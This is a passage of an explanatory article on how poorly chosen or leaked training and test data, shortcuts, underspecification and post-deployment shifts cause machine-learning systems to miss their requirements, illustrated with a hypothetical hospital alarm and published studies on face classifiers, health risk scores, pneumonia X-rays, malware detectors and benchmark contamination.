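# How badly chosen training and test data, and changes after deployment, make machine-learning systems fail their requirements

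## What is a requirement for a machine-learning system, and how can it fail?

Machine learning produces software from examples, whereas in ordinary programming a person writes the rules that turn an input into an output. A person collects example inputs, usually with the recorded right answer (the label) for each. A training procedure then searches a large family of possible programs for one whose outputs fit those labels. This program is the model.

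Ackerman, Barash and colleagues (2022) argue in *Theory and Practice of Quality Assurance for Machine Learning Systems* that a single wrong output is not usually a bug, because nobody expects a model to be right every time. They say developers can state the required behaviour only for many examples taken together. In their example, a self-driving car is allowed to misidentify the type of no more than 5% of vehicles on average.

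A requirement is a checkable statement of what a system must achieve in use. Some requirements name a function, such as warning a nurse about a patient. A quality requirement, which engineers also call a non-functional requirement, states how well the system must work, for instance how accurate, safe or fair it must be. For a model, the quality requirements matter most, because random guessing would also produce warnings. Verification means gathering evidence that a system meets a stated requirement. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson ask for auditable evidence that a model will keep satisfying its requirements on inputs absent from the training data (*2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, guidance from a safety programme at the University of York).

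### The hospital alarm

An invented example makes the usual measures concrete. A hospital wants an alarm that reads patients' records and flags those who are likely to deteriorate. A patient who does deteriorate is a case. The hospital sets two requirements: sensitivity of at least 80% and precision of at least 30%. In testing, 10% of patients are cases, and for every 1,000 patients the results look like this:

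| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Non-cases | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, called recall outside medicine, is the share of real cases that the system flags, here 85 of 100, or 85%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the system leaves unflagged, here 765 of 900, or 85%. Precision is the share of flagged patients who are real cases, here 85 of 220, or about 39%. The alarm meets both requirements on the test data, and the hospital accepts it.

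It may seem odd that an alarm with 85% on both of the other measures is wrong about most of the patients it flags. Non-cases outnumber cases nine to one, so a 15% error rate among them yields 135 false alarms against 85 true ones. In general,

precision = (sensitivity × share of cases) / (sensitivity × share of cases + (1 − specificity) × (1 − share of cases)).

Precision depends on the share of cases among the hospital's patients as well as on the model, so nobody can calculate it from the model alone.

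The model gives each patient a score and flags those whose score is above a threshold the hospital chooses. A lower threshold catches more cases but also raises more false alarms. Developers often report the AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a random case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC measures how well the model ranks patients, but the hospital cannot use it to tell whether the alarm meets either requirement at the chosen threshold.

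The right values for the 80% and 30% thresholds depend on how people use the output, so a requirement must state that use along with the measure. Berry's *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a detector that searches 1,000 images, 200 of which contain a stop sign. It returns 400 images, of which 190 are correct, so its sensitivity is 95% and its precision is 47.5%. That is a good result for people collecting pictures to train another system, because they have to check only 400 images by hand instead of 1,000. In a self-driving car, nobody has time to check the output, and poor precision leads to needless braking and rear-end collisions.

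### What a test score estimates

Developers usually divide their examples into three parts. They fit the model to the training data. They use the validation data to compare candidate models and to choose settings such as the alarm's threshold. The test data they hold back until the end, to estimate how well the finished model will do. The separation matters because a model can simply memorise its training examples, and because the best of fifty candidates on one set of examples probably owes part of its lead to luck on that set. (Safety engineers use "validation" for something else. In the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) it means checking that a system suits its intended purpose.)

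The standard theory assumes that all examples, including those the system will receive in use, come independently from one distribution. "Independently" means that one example carries no information about the next. In medical data, for example, ten records from the same patient break this condition. "One distribution" means that the mix of patients, the measuring devices and the record-keeping habits stay the same throughout. According to Ackerman and colleagues, the fundamental assumption of machine-learning theory is that the data used for learning represent the data the system will encounter after deployment.

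A little notation shows how much rests on this. Let x be an input, y its label, f the model and P the distribution that supplied the examples. A loss function attaches a penalty to each output; the simplest gives 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of the model is its expected loss over the distribution:

R_P(f) = E_P[loss(f(x), y)].

With the simple loss, risk is the error rate, which is 15% for the hospital alarm. The alarm's sensitivity is one minus its risk computed on cases only.

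Nobody can compute R_P(f) exactly, because nobody holds all of P. The test score is the average loss on a finite number of draws from it, and it settles towards R_P(f) as the number grows. The typical error falls with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many test patients halve it. But suppose that the patients in actual use come from a different distribution, Q. The hospital cares about R_Q(f), and

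R_Q(f) = test score + (R_P(f) − test score) + (R_Q(f) − R_P(f)).

The first bracket is sampling error, which more test data will shrink. The second is the price of the difference between the test conditions and the operating conditions, meaning the population, place, period and manner in which people use the system. More data from P do nothing to it. They do not even reveal that it exists. A million test patients from one hospital pin down the alarm's risk at that hospital and leave its risk at another open. (P and Q can differ in several ways, with different consequences.)

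### A specification needs a world to work in

Software engineers described much the same gap, without using statistics, before machine learning was common. In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, Jackson and Zave (1995) distinguish the machine (the computer and its program) from the environment where it is installed. A requirement describes what people want to be true in the environment, while a specification describes only how the machine must behave at its boundary with the environment.

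Jackson and Zave's worked example is a turnstile at a zoo. The zoo wants to prevent unpaid entry, so it requires that the number of entries never exceed the number of coins inserted. This still lets a teacher pay for a whole class in advance. A programmer cannot implement the requirement directly, because the computer receives no signal when a visitor enters. It receives a signal when a coin drops and when a visitor pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the turnstile. Jackson and Zave therefore add facts about the turnstile: pushes and entries alternate, nobody can push while the lock is on, and a hydraulic damper keeps successive pushes at least 760 milliseconds apart. Given these facts, a program can meet the requirement by locking the turnstile within 760 milliseconds whenever the number of pushes reaches the number of coins.

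Now suppose the damper wears out and a second visitor can push after half a second. The program may still meet its specification exactly while people get in free.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, condenses the argument into one line:

E, S ⊢ R.

E stands for the assertions about the environment, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol between them means that R follows from E and S by deduction. A machine that satisfies S guarantees R only where E is true. Jackson adds that E has to describe the environment as it will be once the machine is running, and that the machine's arrival may itself change traffic patterns or people's habits in ways that are very hard to predict. If the prediction is wrong, an assertion in E will later turn out to be false.

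Correct reasoning from a false assumption can be dangerous. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* discusses a controller that releases a car's handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that this happens only when the driver presses the accelerator. But on a hot day the air conditioner also speeds up the engine. The paper also mentions a real incident, the landing of an Airbus A320 at Warsaw in the rain. It suggests that the braking logic might have assumed that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway, which is false when a plane skids on a film of water.

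### When examples replace the specification

In a learned system, S itself becomes hard to write down. *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) contrasts a function that computes tax deductions with one that transcribes speech. The description of the first refers the programmer to the relevant part of the tax code. The description of the second contains little more than the instruction to return the words in an audio file, which states a purpose but gives a tester no way to decide whether a given transcript is correct, or good enough. Kästner observes that people turn to machine learning precisely because they do not know how to specify the function they want, and so they argue from observed results rather than from rules.

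The contrast is easy to exaggerate. Kästner also notes that ordinary software rarely has a complete formal specification, and that engineers have long built safe systems from unreliable parts. Still, people who disagree about the tax function can consult a text, while those who disagree about the hospital alarm have only past patients and their outcomes to go on.

According to the National Academies, the data specify how a learned component should function, and this specification is always incomplete because no one can collect every possible combination of inputs. Developers cover the gaps by assuming smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get an output between their labels.

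Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, treat the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as the design specification. In their example of a driving system, the test data should reflect 40% fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights. Each condition also has its own targets. The model should recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles on a fine day, and 85% of both on a fine night. In common practice, however, developers gather whatever data they can and split it into training and test sets. The two sets therefore resemble each other, but their relation to the data in operation is unknown or silently assumed.

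Writing down the intended conditions is a clear improvement. Under Jackson and Zave's separation, though, the hospital's requirement concerns its patients, and the test set is evidence about them, which may be good or bad. If the test data were literally the requirement, an alarm that passed the test could not fail its requirement, however many patients it missed.

Berry adds the data to Jackson and Zave's formula by requiring the assumptions about the world to include a statement that the learning data are true and representative of the real world. The choice of data thus becomes an assumption about the environment, like the one about the turnstile's damper, but it is far harder to check. An engineer can time the damper with a stopwatch, but whether the hospital's records represent its patients depends on a great many facts about who comes to the hospital, which tests doctors order and how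 staff record the results, and usually nobody has listed them. Van Lamsweerde remarks that older methods offer little support for requirements of the form "in at least X% of cases", and both of the hospital's requirements have this form. Practitioners find such requirements hard to write, and *From Failure to Alignment A Requirements Engineering Framework for Machine Learning* (2026) reports that a systematic process for them is still missing.

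### Two ways for the assumption to be false

A machine-learning system can fail because its data never represented the conditions in which it operates. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) describes developers who tried to build models to detect Covid-19 from scans but ended up with ones that distinguished adults from children, because the scans without the disease came from children. Test scans from the same pool would have had the same flaw, so a model that had learned to recognise children would have scored well on them.

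Alternatively, the data may have been representative when the system was tested, but something changed afterwards. Ackerman and colleagues describe a customer-service chatbot that passes 5% of calls to a human on average and should hardly ever pass on more than 10%. When customers start calling about different things, the share rises well above 10%, even though the developers built and tested the system properly.

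One device can be open to both failures. *Requirement Engineering Challenges for AI-intense Systems Development* (Heyn, 2021) describes a sensor for electrical switchboards that should recognise an electric arc within milliseconds and trip a circuit breaker. An arc's characteristics depend on the equipment connected to the board. If an identical sensor is installed in a switchboard with different loads, its training data may not represent the arcs there. Even in the original switchboard, ageing components may slowly alter the arcs that the sensor was trained to recognise. The sensor is a planned use and the paper reports no actual failure, but the same problem applies to other machine-learning systems, because developers fix the context in which a system can be expected to work when they select its training and test data.

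Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. Drift is distribution shift that develops over time after deployment. A system can also start to fail because its own behaviour changes, for instance when the supplier of the hospital alarm installs a new version of the model, even though the patients have not changed.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If the alarm's test patients never resembled the ward's, the evidence was already poor when the alarm was accepted, and better data could have exposed the problem then. If the ward changes two years later, the original test was sound, and only checks during use will catch the failure. Sometimes which of the two has happened depends on the written requirement. Suppose the alarm was tested only on summer patients and fails in January. If the hospital asked for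 an alarm that works all year, the data never represented the operating conditions, but if it asked only for a summer trial and then left the alarm running, the conditions changed.

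## How does the choice of training data cause a system to fail its requirements?

A model is trained on examples rather than on the requirement itself, so training can help meet the requirement only as far as the examples reflect it. Developers can choose badly when they decide whom to include, whose outcomes to record and what to count as the right answer. They can also collect accurate examples that contain a misleading cue, or examples that don't determine how the model should behave in situations they don't cover.

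### Missing groups and conditions

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 patients in the hospital alarm's training data are on dialysis. The error rate that training minimises is then a weighted average:

overall error = 0.98 × error on other patients + 0.02 × error on dialysis patients.

By this measure, a change to the model that lowers the error on other patients by one percentage point is worth making even if it raises the error on dialysis patients by 48 points. A flexible model can often do well on both groups, but it still needs examples. If 10% of dialysis patients deteriorate, the data contain two such cases per 1,000 patients, which is very little to learn from. If the data contain no dialysis patients, the alarm's output for them depends on how the model happens to extrapolate from everyone else.

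Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, audited three commercial products that classify the face in a photo as male or female. They first examined two existing benchmarks for face analysis and found that people with lighter skin made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. So they built a new test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries, and a dermatologist assigned the skin types. The error rates were:

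| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Differences in photo quality could have produced a similar pattern, because the Nordic portraits tended to have a higher resolution. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison using only the South African portraits, which were of consistent quality and showed members of parliament with a wide range of skin types. On these portraits, the three products misclassified between 23.8% and 36.0% of darker-skinned women and at most 1.6% of lighter-skinned men.

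None of the companies said what training data it had used, so it is only an inference that a shortage of darker-skinned women in that data caused these errors. The inference is plausible, but skin colour alone cannot explain the errors, because Face++ did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with facial shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were rarer in the training data. They ran the audit in April and May 2017, and the figures apply to the products as they were then.

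### Labels for some people only

A bank has repayment records only for the applicants whom its loan officers accepted. A model trained on those records learns only about these applicants, but the bank uses it on everyone who applies.

Let S = 1 mean that a person's outcome is on record. Training on the records estimates P(y | x, S = 1), the chance of an outcome among recorded people with features x, but the bank needs P(y | x) for all applicants. The two are equal if the officers decided using only the information in x. If they also rejected people after interviews that were not recorded in the file, the accepted applicants are safer than rejected applicants with identical files, and the model will underestimate the risk of the rejected applicants. If the officers never accepted a certain kind of applicant, the records contain no outcomes for that kind.

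The hospital alarm can fail in the same way. Suppose the hospital records a deterioration only when a blood test confirms it, and doctors order the blood test only for patients who worry them. Of every 1,000 patients, 100 deteriorate, and the blood test confirms 80 of these cases. The other 20 patients show few outward signs, so nobody tests them and the records list them as healthy. A model trained on these records learns not to flag such patients. The test data come from the same records, so they contain the same errors. An alarm that flags 68 of the 80 recorded cases and none of the 20 unrecorded ones has a measured sensitivity of 85% but a true sensitivity of 68%, well short of the required 80%. If the developers instead left out all untested patients, the model would learn only from patients who had already worried a doctor, for whom an alarm is least useful.

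Such failures are hard to document in real systems, because a researcher would need the very outcomes that nobody recorded. It is easier to show how strongly selection shapes a data set. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, compared chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. The share with signs of pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in an Indiana network. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. (Mount Sinai's labels also counted a report as positive when the radiologist merely mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which accounts for part of the gap.)

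Zech and colleagues also warn about models that detect collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. In the NIH data, images labeled as showing a collapsed lung often show the tube too, so a model could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. In an emergency department, where patients arrive untreated, such a model might miss the people who most need treatment.

### A label that stands for something else

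Developers often cannot record what they want to predict, so they train the system to predict something that usually correlates with it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for a programme of extra care, such as appointments with dedicated nurses. The algorithm gives every patient a risk score. The health system in the study automatically identifies patients who score above the 97th percentile for the programme and refers those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. The programme is for people with complex health needs, but the developers trained the algorithm to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year.

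The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of one academic hospital. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. To find the cause, Obermeyer and colleagues asked whether

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White],

that is, whether Black and White patients with the same score R have the same average outcome Y. If Y is spending, they roughly do. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. If Y is health, they do not. Black patients with a given number of chronic illnesses cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number, and the researchers point to barriers to access and lower trust in the health system as likely reasons. A model that predicts spending accurately will therefore give a Black patient a lower score than an equally ill White patient. The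 algorithm did not use race as an input, which did nothing to prevent this.

In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health disappeared. This raised the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also trained three new models in the same way on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total spending, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The model trained on chronic conditions was worse at predicting spending. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on total spending.

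Doctors made the final decisions on many of these patients but corrected little of the racial disparity. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores.

The manufacturer's choice to predict cost was conventional. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it also judged them on how well they predicted cost. The algorithm would have met a requirement to predict next year's spending. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias on a national data set of more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost with health. The new label reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, or by 84% according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*.

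### A cue that works only where the data came from

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but does not reliably predict it when the system is in use. The X-ray study by Zech and colleagues shows how one arises. They trained a neural network to detect pneumonia, using images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the two sources combined, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on the NIH images alone, and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

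A model can have a higher AUC on two hospitals together than on either one because the AUC measures how often the model ranks a randomly drawn case above a randomly drawn non-case. About 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the non-cases came from the NIH. In about 73% of random pairs, therefore, the case is from Mount Sinai and the non-case is from the NIH, so knowing the hospitals is enough to rank the pair correctly. In nearly all other pairs, both images are from the same hospital, and a guess is right half the time, which adds 13 percentage points for a total of 86%. When the researchers tested a rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by hospital, its AUC was 0.861.

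A network can identify the hospital an X-ray came from without being given the hospital's name. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to recognise the source, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left and right, but most other regions of the image were also sufficient. Within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish inpatient scans from emergency-department scans every time. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the researchers noticed the visible differences only when they inspected the images by hand.

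To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, they built artificial cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with 5% pneumonia overall. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai's rate was 9.9% and the NIH's was 0.1%, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because there were only 39 cases, and the 95% interval around 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730. The widening gap between the two hospitals and Indiana is therefore much clearer than the exact size of the fall in Indiana.

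The hospital where an X-ray was taken is a good predictor of pneumonia in the pooled data, so a training procedure that ignored it would score worse on that data. Relying on it is a fault because the system is required to find pneumonia in X-rays, including those from hospitals outside the pool.

### Models that the data cannot tell apart

Suppose the alarm's training records contain each patient's pulse twice, once from a bedside monitor and once from a nurse's entry, and the two always agree. A model that relies on the monitor will get the same test score as one that relies on the nurse's entries. But on a night when the nurses enter their readings hours late, only the model that uses the monitor works. Nothing in the data favours either model, so which one the hospital gets may depend on the random numbers used to start training.

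*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. One of those models may also behave well outside that distribution, but the pipeline returns it only by luck. With the pneumonia shortcut, the model that relied on identifying the hospital scored better, so one would expect two training runs to go wrong in the same way.

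Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. On ordinary test images the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation grew to 2.4 points. The lower average is the familiar effect of distribution shift, while the wider spread is evidence of underspecification. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on distorted ones.

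D'Amour and colleagues found the same in a medical model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten copies of the model differed more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. Only 287 images came from the new camera, but a statistical check suggested that the small number did not account for the difference (p = 0.007). The researchers found weaker evidence in a model that classifies skin conditions. Ten copies of that model varied in accuracy within each skin type, but the variation was hard to attribute to chance for only one of the four types tested (p = 0.03), and the researchers describe the result as exploratory.

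A hospital that has approved one copy of a model therefore has limited reason to trust another copy trained on the same data, even if their test scores match. Because the ordinary test score cannot tell such copies apart, D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a behaviour that the application needs.

### Experience that the design did not use

In March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the software's behaviour second by second.

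To predict where an object would go, the software assigned it a goal based on its class. For example, it expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along the lane. It assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from the pedestrian's past movement that she would cross, but only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

It never did so. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then alternated between unknown object and vehicle before settling for a while on bicycle. Each time the class changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object that was standing still or travelling along the neighbouring lane. It recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it was worried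 about false alarms.

In Jackson and Zave's terms, the design relied on a false assertion about the environment, roughly that people cross at crosswalks. Lack of experience doesn't explain the mistake, because Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally met people crossing midblock and were trained for it. According to the NTSB, Uber later changed the software to treat crossing midblock as a possible goal for pedestrians and to keep an object's history when its class changed. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

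The crash had other causes too. The NTSB said the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor.

### When more or better balanced data help

Collecting more data, the usual advice, often helps when a group is missing from the training data. Records from a dialysis clinic, for example, would supply the examples that the alarm's training data lacks. But a new source also differs in its equipment and its proportion of cases, and such differences caused the pneumonia shortcut.

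Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, measured how often adding training data from a second hospital makes a model less accurate for some patients. They used four public collections of chest X-rays and nine labels, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. For each pair of collections, they trained one model on the first and another on both, then tested both models on new images from the two hospitals. They split the test images into four groups, diseased and healthy at each hospital, and recorded the lowest accuracy among the groups. In 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), adding the second hospital's data reduced this worst-group accuracy, even though the test included images from that hospital, which should have been the most favourable case for adding data. When they kept the total number of training images constant, the share rose to 51%, so part of the benefit in the other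 comparisons came from having more images.

To test whether a shortcut was responsible, Compton and colleagues separated the groups that a guess based on the hospital alone would get right from those it would get wrong. In 37 of the 47 cases of harm, accuracy rose in the groups the guess would get right and fell in the others, as expected if the model had begun to use the hospital as a cue. The effect of adding a second hospital's data also varied by disease, nearly always improving detection of an enlarged heart but often worsening detection of pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see, so the model relies less on other cues.

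These results are a good reason to check each added source, but they do not show that pooling is usually a mistake. The median worst-group accuracy was 36% for an enlarged heart and 16% for pneumonia, so many of these models would have failed any serious requirement with or without a second hospital. In the earlier Indiana test, the models that Zech and colleagues trained on data from the NIH or Mount Sinai alone had AUCs of 0.725 and 0.756, while the model trained on both had 0.815. With 39 cases, the difference could be chance. There is no sign that pooling harmed the model in Indiana, though it did make the internal test score far too optimistic.

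A more targeted remedy is balancing, in which developers discard images until the disease is equally common at every hospital, so that the hospital no longer predicts the disease. This removed the gap between internal and external results in the artificial cohorts with equal pneumonia rates. Compton and colleagues found that balancing often helped but sometimes left worst-group accuracy lower than training on a single hospital. Discarding images has the drawback of leaving less data for training. They also argue on theoretical grounds that balancing the data does not guarantee that the model will ignore the hospital.

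Balancing cases and non-cases in the test data can also inflate the measured precision. If the hospital tests its alarm on equal numbers of each, the precision is 85%, compared with 39% for the same alarm when 10% of patients are cases.

The hospital needs different data, not just more of the same kind, to solve the remaining problems. It could learn about the patients whom doctors never test by testing a random sample of them. It needs records in which the monitor and the nurse's entry disagree to distinguish the model that uses the monitor from the one that uses the nurse's entry. If the label is spending, adding patients will only make the prediction of spending more precise.

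### What pretraining changes

Developers now commonly start with a model already trained on a very large, general dataset, then adapt it to their task with a smaller set of examples. The first stage, called pretraining, exposes the model to many conditions that the smaller set lacks.

D'Amour and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images. The larger network was more accurate under unfamiliar conditions. Its average accuracy was 52.0%, against 25.9% for ResNet-50, on ObjectNet, a set of photos that show familiar objects in unusual settings. On pixelated images it was 55.5% against 19.7%. Both the extra data and the larger network may have contributed.

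Underspecification persisted in the larger network. Across 30 copies, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary images and 1.9 points on images with very low contrast, compared with only 0.8 points for the ResNet-50 copies on the low-contrast images. D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in the language model BERT. They pretrained it five times on the same text and adapted each version 20 times, and how much the resulting models relied on gender stereotypes varied with the random seed in both stages.

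Smaller amounts of pretraining did not prevent shortcuts in two studies. Zech and colleagues and Compton and colleagues both started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photos, but their pneumonia models still learned to rely on which hospital an image came from.

All of these models are small by the standards of 2026, and current ones may depend less on such cues. However, increasing a model's size does not supply unrecorded patient outcomes or correct a label that measures the wrong thing. A larger model trained on medical spending should predict spending more accurately, but Obermeyer and colleagues showed that accurate predictions of spending understate how ill Black patients are.

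## When do test results wrongly show that a requirement is met?

Testing misses several of the faults described so far because developers usually draw the test data from the same records as the training data. Even when the records are sound, a test can mislead if the procedure gives the model information that it will not have in use, or if developers conclude more from the score than it supports.

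### Leakage

Leakage occurs when training or testing uses information that would not be available in real use. Suppose the hospital alarm's records include a field for transfers to intensive care, which staff fill in after a patient has deteriorated. A model that relies on this field will score very well on past records but fail on the ward, because the field is still empty when the nurse needs the warning.

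Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered reviews that had found such errors in published research. The reviews covered 17 fields, including medicine, satellite imaging and computer security, and identified 294 affected papers. This is a count of known cases and not a rate, since most papers have never had such a review. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage, all of which could affect the hospital alarm:

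| Type of leakage | How the alarm's developers could cause it |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | They score the alarm on its own training patients |
| Joint preprocessing | They fill in missing blood pressures with an average that includes the test patients |
| Joint selection of inputs | They pick the 20 most predictive measurements using all patients, and only then set some aside for testing |
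| Duplicates | They leave two copies of one hospital stay in the data, and each set receives one |
| Illegitimate input | They let the model see the transfer to intensive care |
| Leakage from the future | They train on patients from 2025 and test on patients from 2023 |
| Dependent examples | They put a patient's Monday record in the training set and the Tuesday record in the test set |
| Unrepresentative test set | They drop patients whose outcome was hard to judge |

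Using test data to choose a model's inputs can look harmless, but it can make the measured error rate far too low. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, simulates 50 people with random labels and 5,000 random measurements each, so no model can beat guessing. If a researcher picks the 100 measurements that correlate best with the labels across all 50 people, and only then holds some people out for testing, the measured error rate is about 3%, although the true rate is 50%.

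Kapoor and Narayanan also reran four studies in which complex models had appeared to predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, a simple, decades-old method. All four contained leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression.

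### Where to divide the data

Developers usually create a test set by picking examples at random. This works for a law firm that labels a sample of documents from an archive and wants a model to sort the rest. The hospital's alarm, however, will be used on patients who are not in its records. If the developers split the records at random, most test patients will also have records in the training set, and the model can score well by recognising the patient. The test data should instead differ from the training data in the same ways that the data in use will. Developers should split the data by patient if the system will be used on new patients, by site if other hospitals will install it, and by date if it will run in the future, as nearly every system does.

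*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019) measured how the dates of training and test apps affect the scores of programs that detect malicious Android apps. Researchers had published F1 scores as high as 0.99 for such detectors. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, and 1 is perfect.) But they often split their apps into training and test sets at random, so a detector could be trained on malware from 2016 and tested on malware from 2014. Malware comes in families whose members share code, so a detector trained on later members of a family can easily detect earlier ones. A detector in use lacks this advantage because it can't be trained on malware that hasn't been released yet.

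Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a realistic test of a malware detector. Every training app must be older than every test app. The harmless and malicious apps must come from the same period, or the detector can tell them apart by signs of their age. The test set must also contain a realistic share of malware, which they put at about 10%, because precision rises with that share. They tested three published detectors on 129,000 apps from 2014 to 2016. One of them had an F1 of 0.91 with random splits. When it was trained only on apps from the first year, its F1 averaged 0.58 over the following two years.

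A split by date leaves the newest examples out of the training data, so it can understate how well a model would do if its developers retrained it on all the data before release. It also tests the model only on changes that occurred during the test period. For a system that has to work next year, these errors are much smaller than the error from a random split.

### Using the same test again

A test set gives an unbiased estimate the first time developers use it. Suppose that they build 50 versions of the alarm, all with a true sensitivity of exactly 80%, and test each on the same 400 cases. The typical error of each measurement is

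√(0.80 × 0.20 / 400) = 0.02,

or two percentage points. The highest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.25 typical errors above the mean, so the best version will appear to have a sensitivity of about 84.5%. The developers would report this figure in good faith. (Similar models tend to miss the same patients, which makes the real effect smaller.) This is the reason for comparing candidates on validation data and keeping the test data for the winner.

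For almost a decade, researchers tuned image classifiers against the same public ImageNet test images, which can inflate accuracy on those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points. However, newer models' lead over older ones grew slightly on the new images, whereas overuse of the old test should have made it shrink. Recht and colleagues therefore concluded that the new images were a little harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later traced most of an 11.7-point drop to a statistical bias in how the new test was matched to the old one for difficulty, leaving 3.6 points unexplained.

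This should reassure anyone who reuses a test set to rank models, but it is much less reassuring for a buyer with a fixed requirement. A model could pass a 70% threshold on one test set and fail it on another built by the same procedure.

Selection is a bigger problem when developers can choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, before releasing Llama 4.

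Test questions can also appear in a language model's training data, which is called contamination. Models are trained on text and code from the internet, where many benchmarks, and often their answers, are public. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) studied a benchmark that tests whether models can fix real bugs in public software projects. The models were given only the description of a bug, without the code, and had to name the file that contained it. The best model named the right file for up to 76% of the benchmark's bugs, but for at most 53% in projects outside the benchmark. Some descriptions reveal the file, so a model can get some answers right without having memorised them. The gap between the two groups is evidence of memorisation, though the projects may also differ in other ways.

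In early 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark's main version, SWE-benchVerified, after finding that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem's wording, for some of the tasks. New or secret questions prevent this, but a developer can still inflate their score on secret questions by submitting 50 versions and keeping the best.

### What an average can hide

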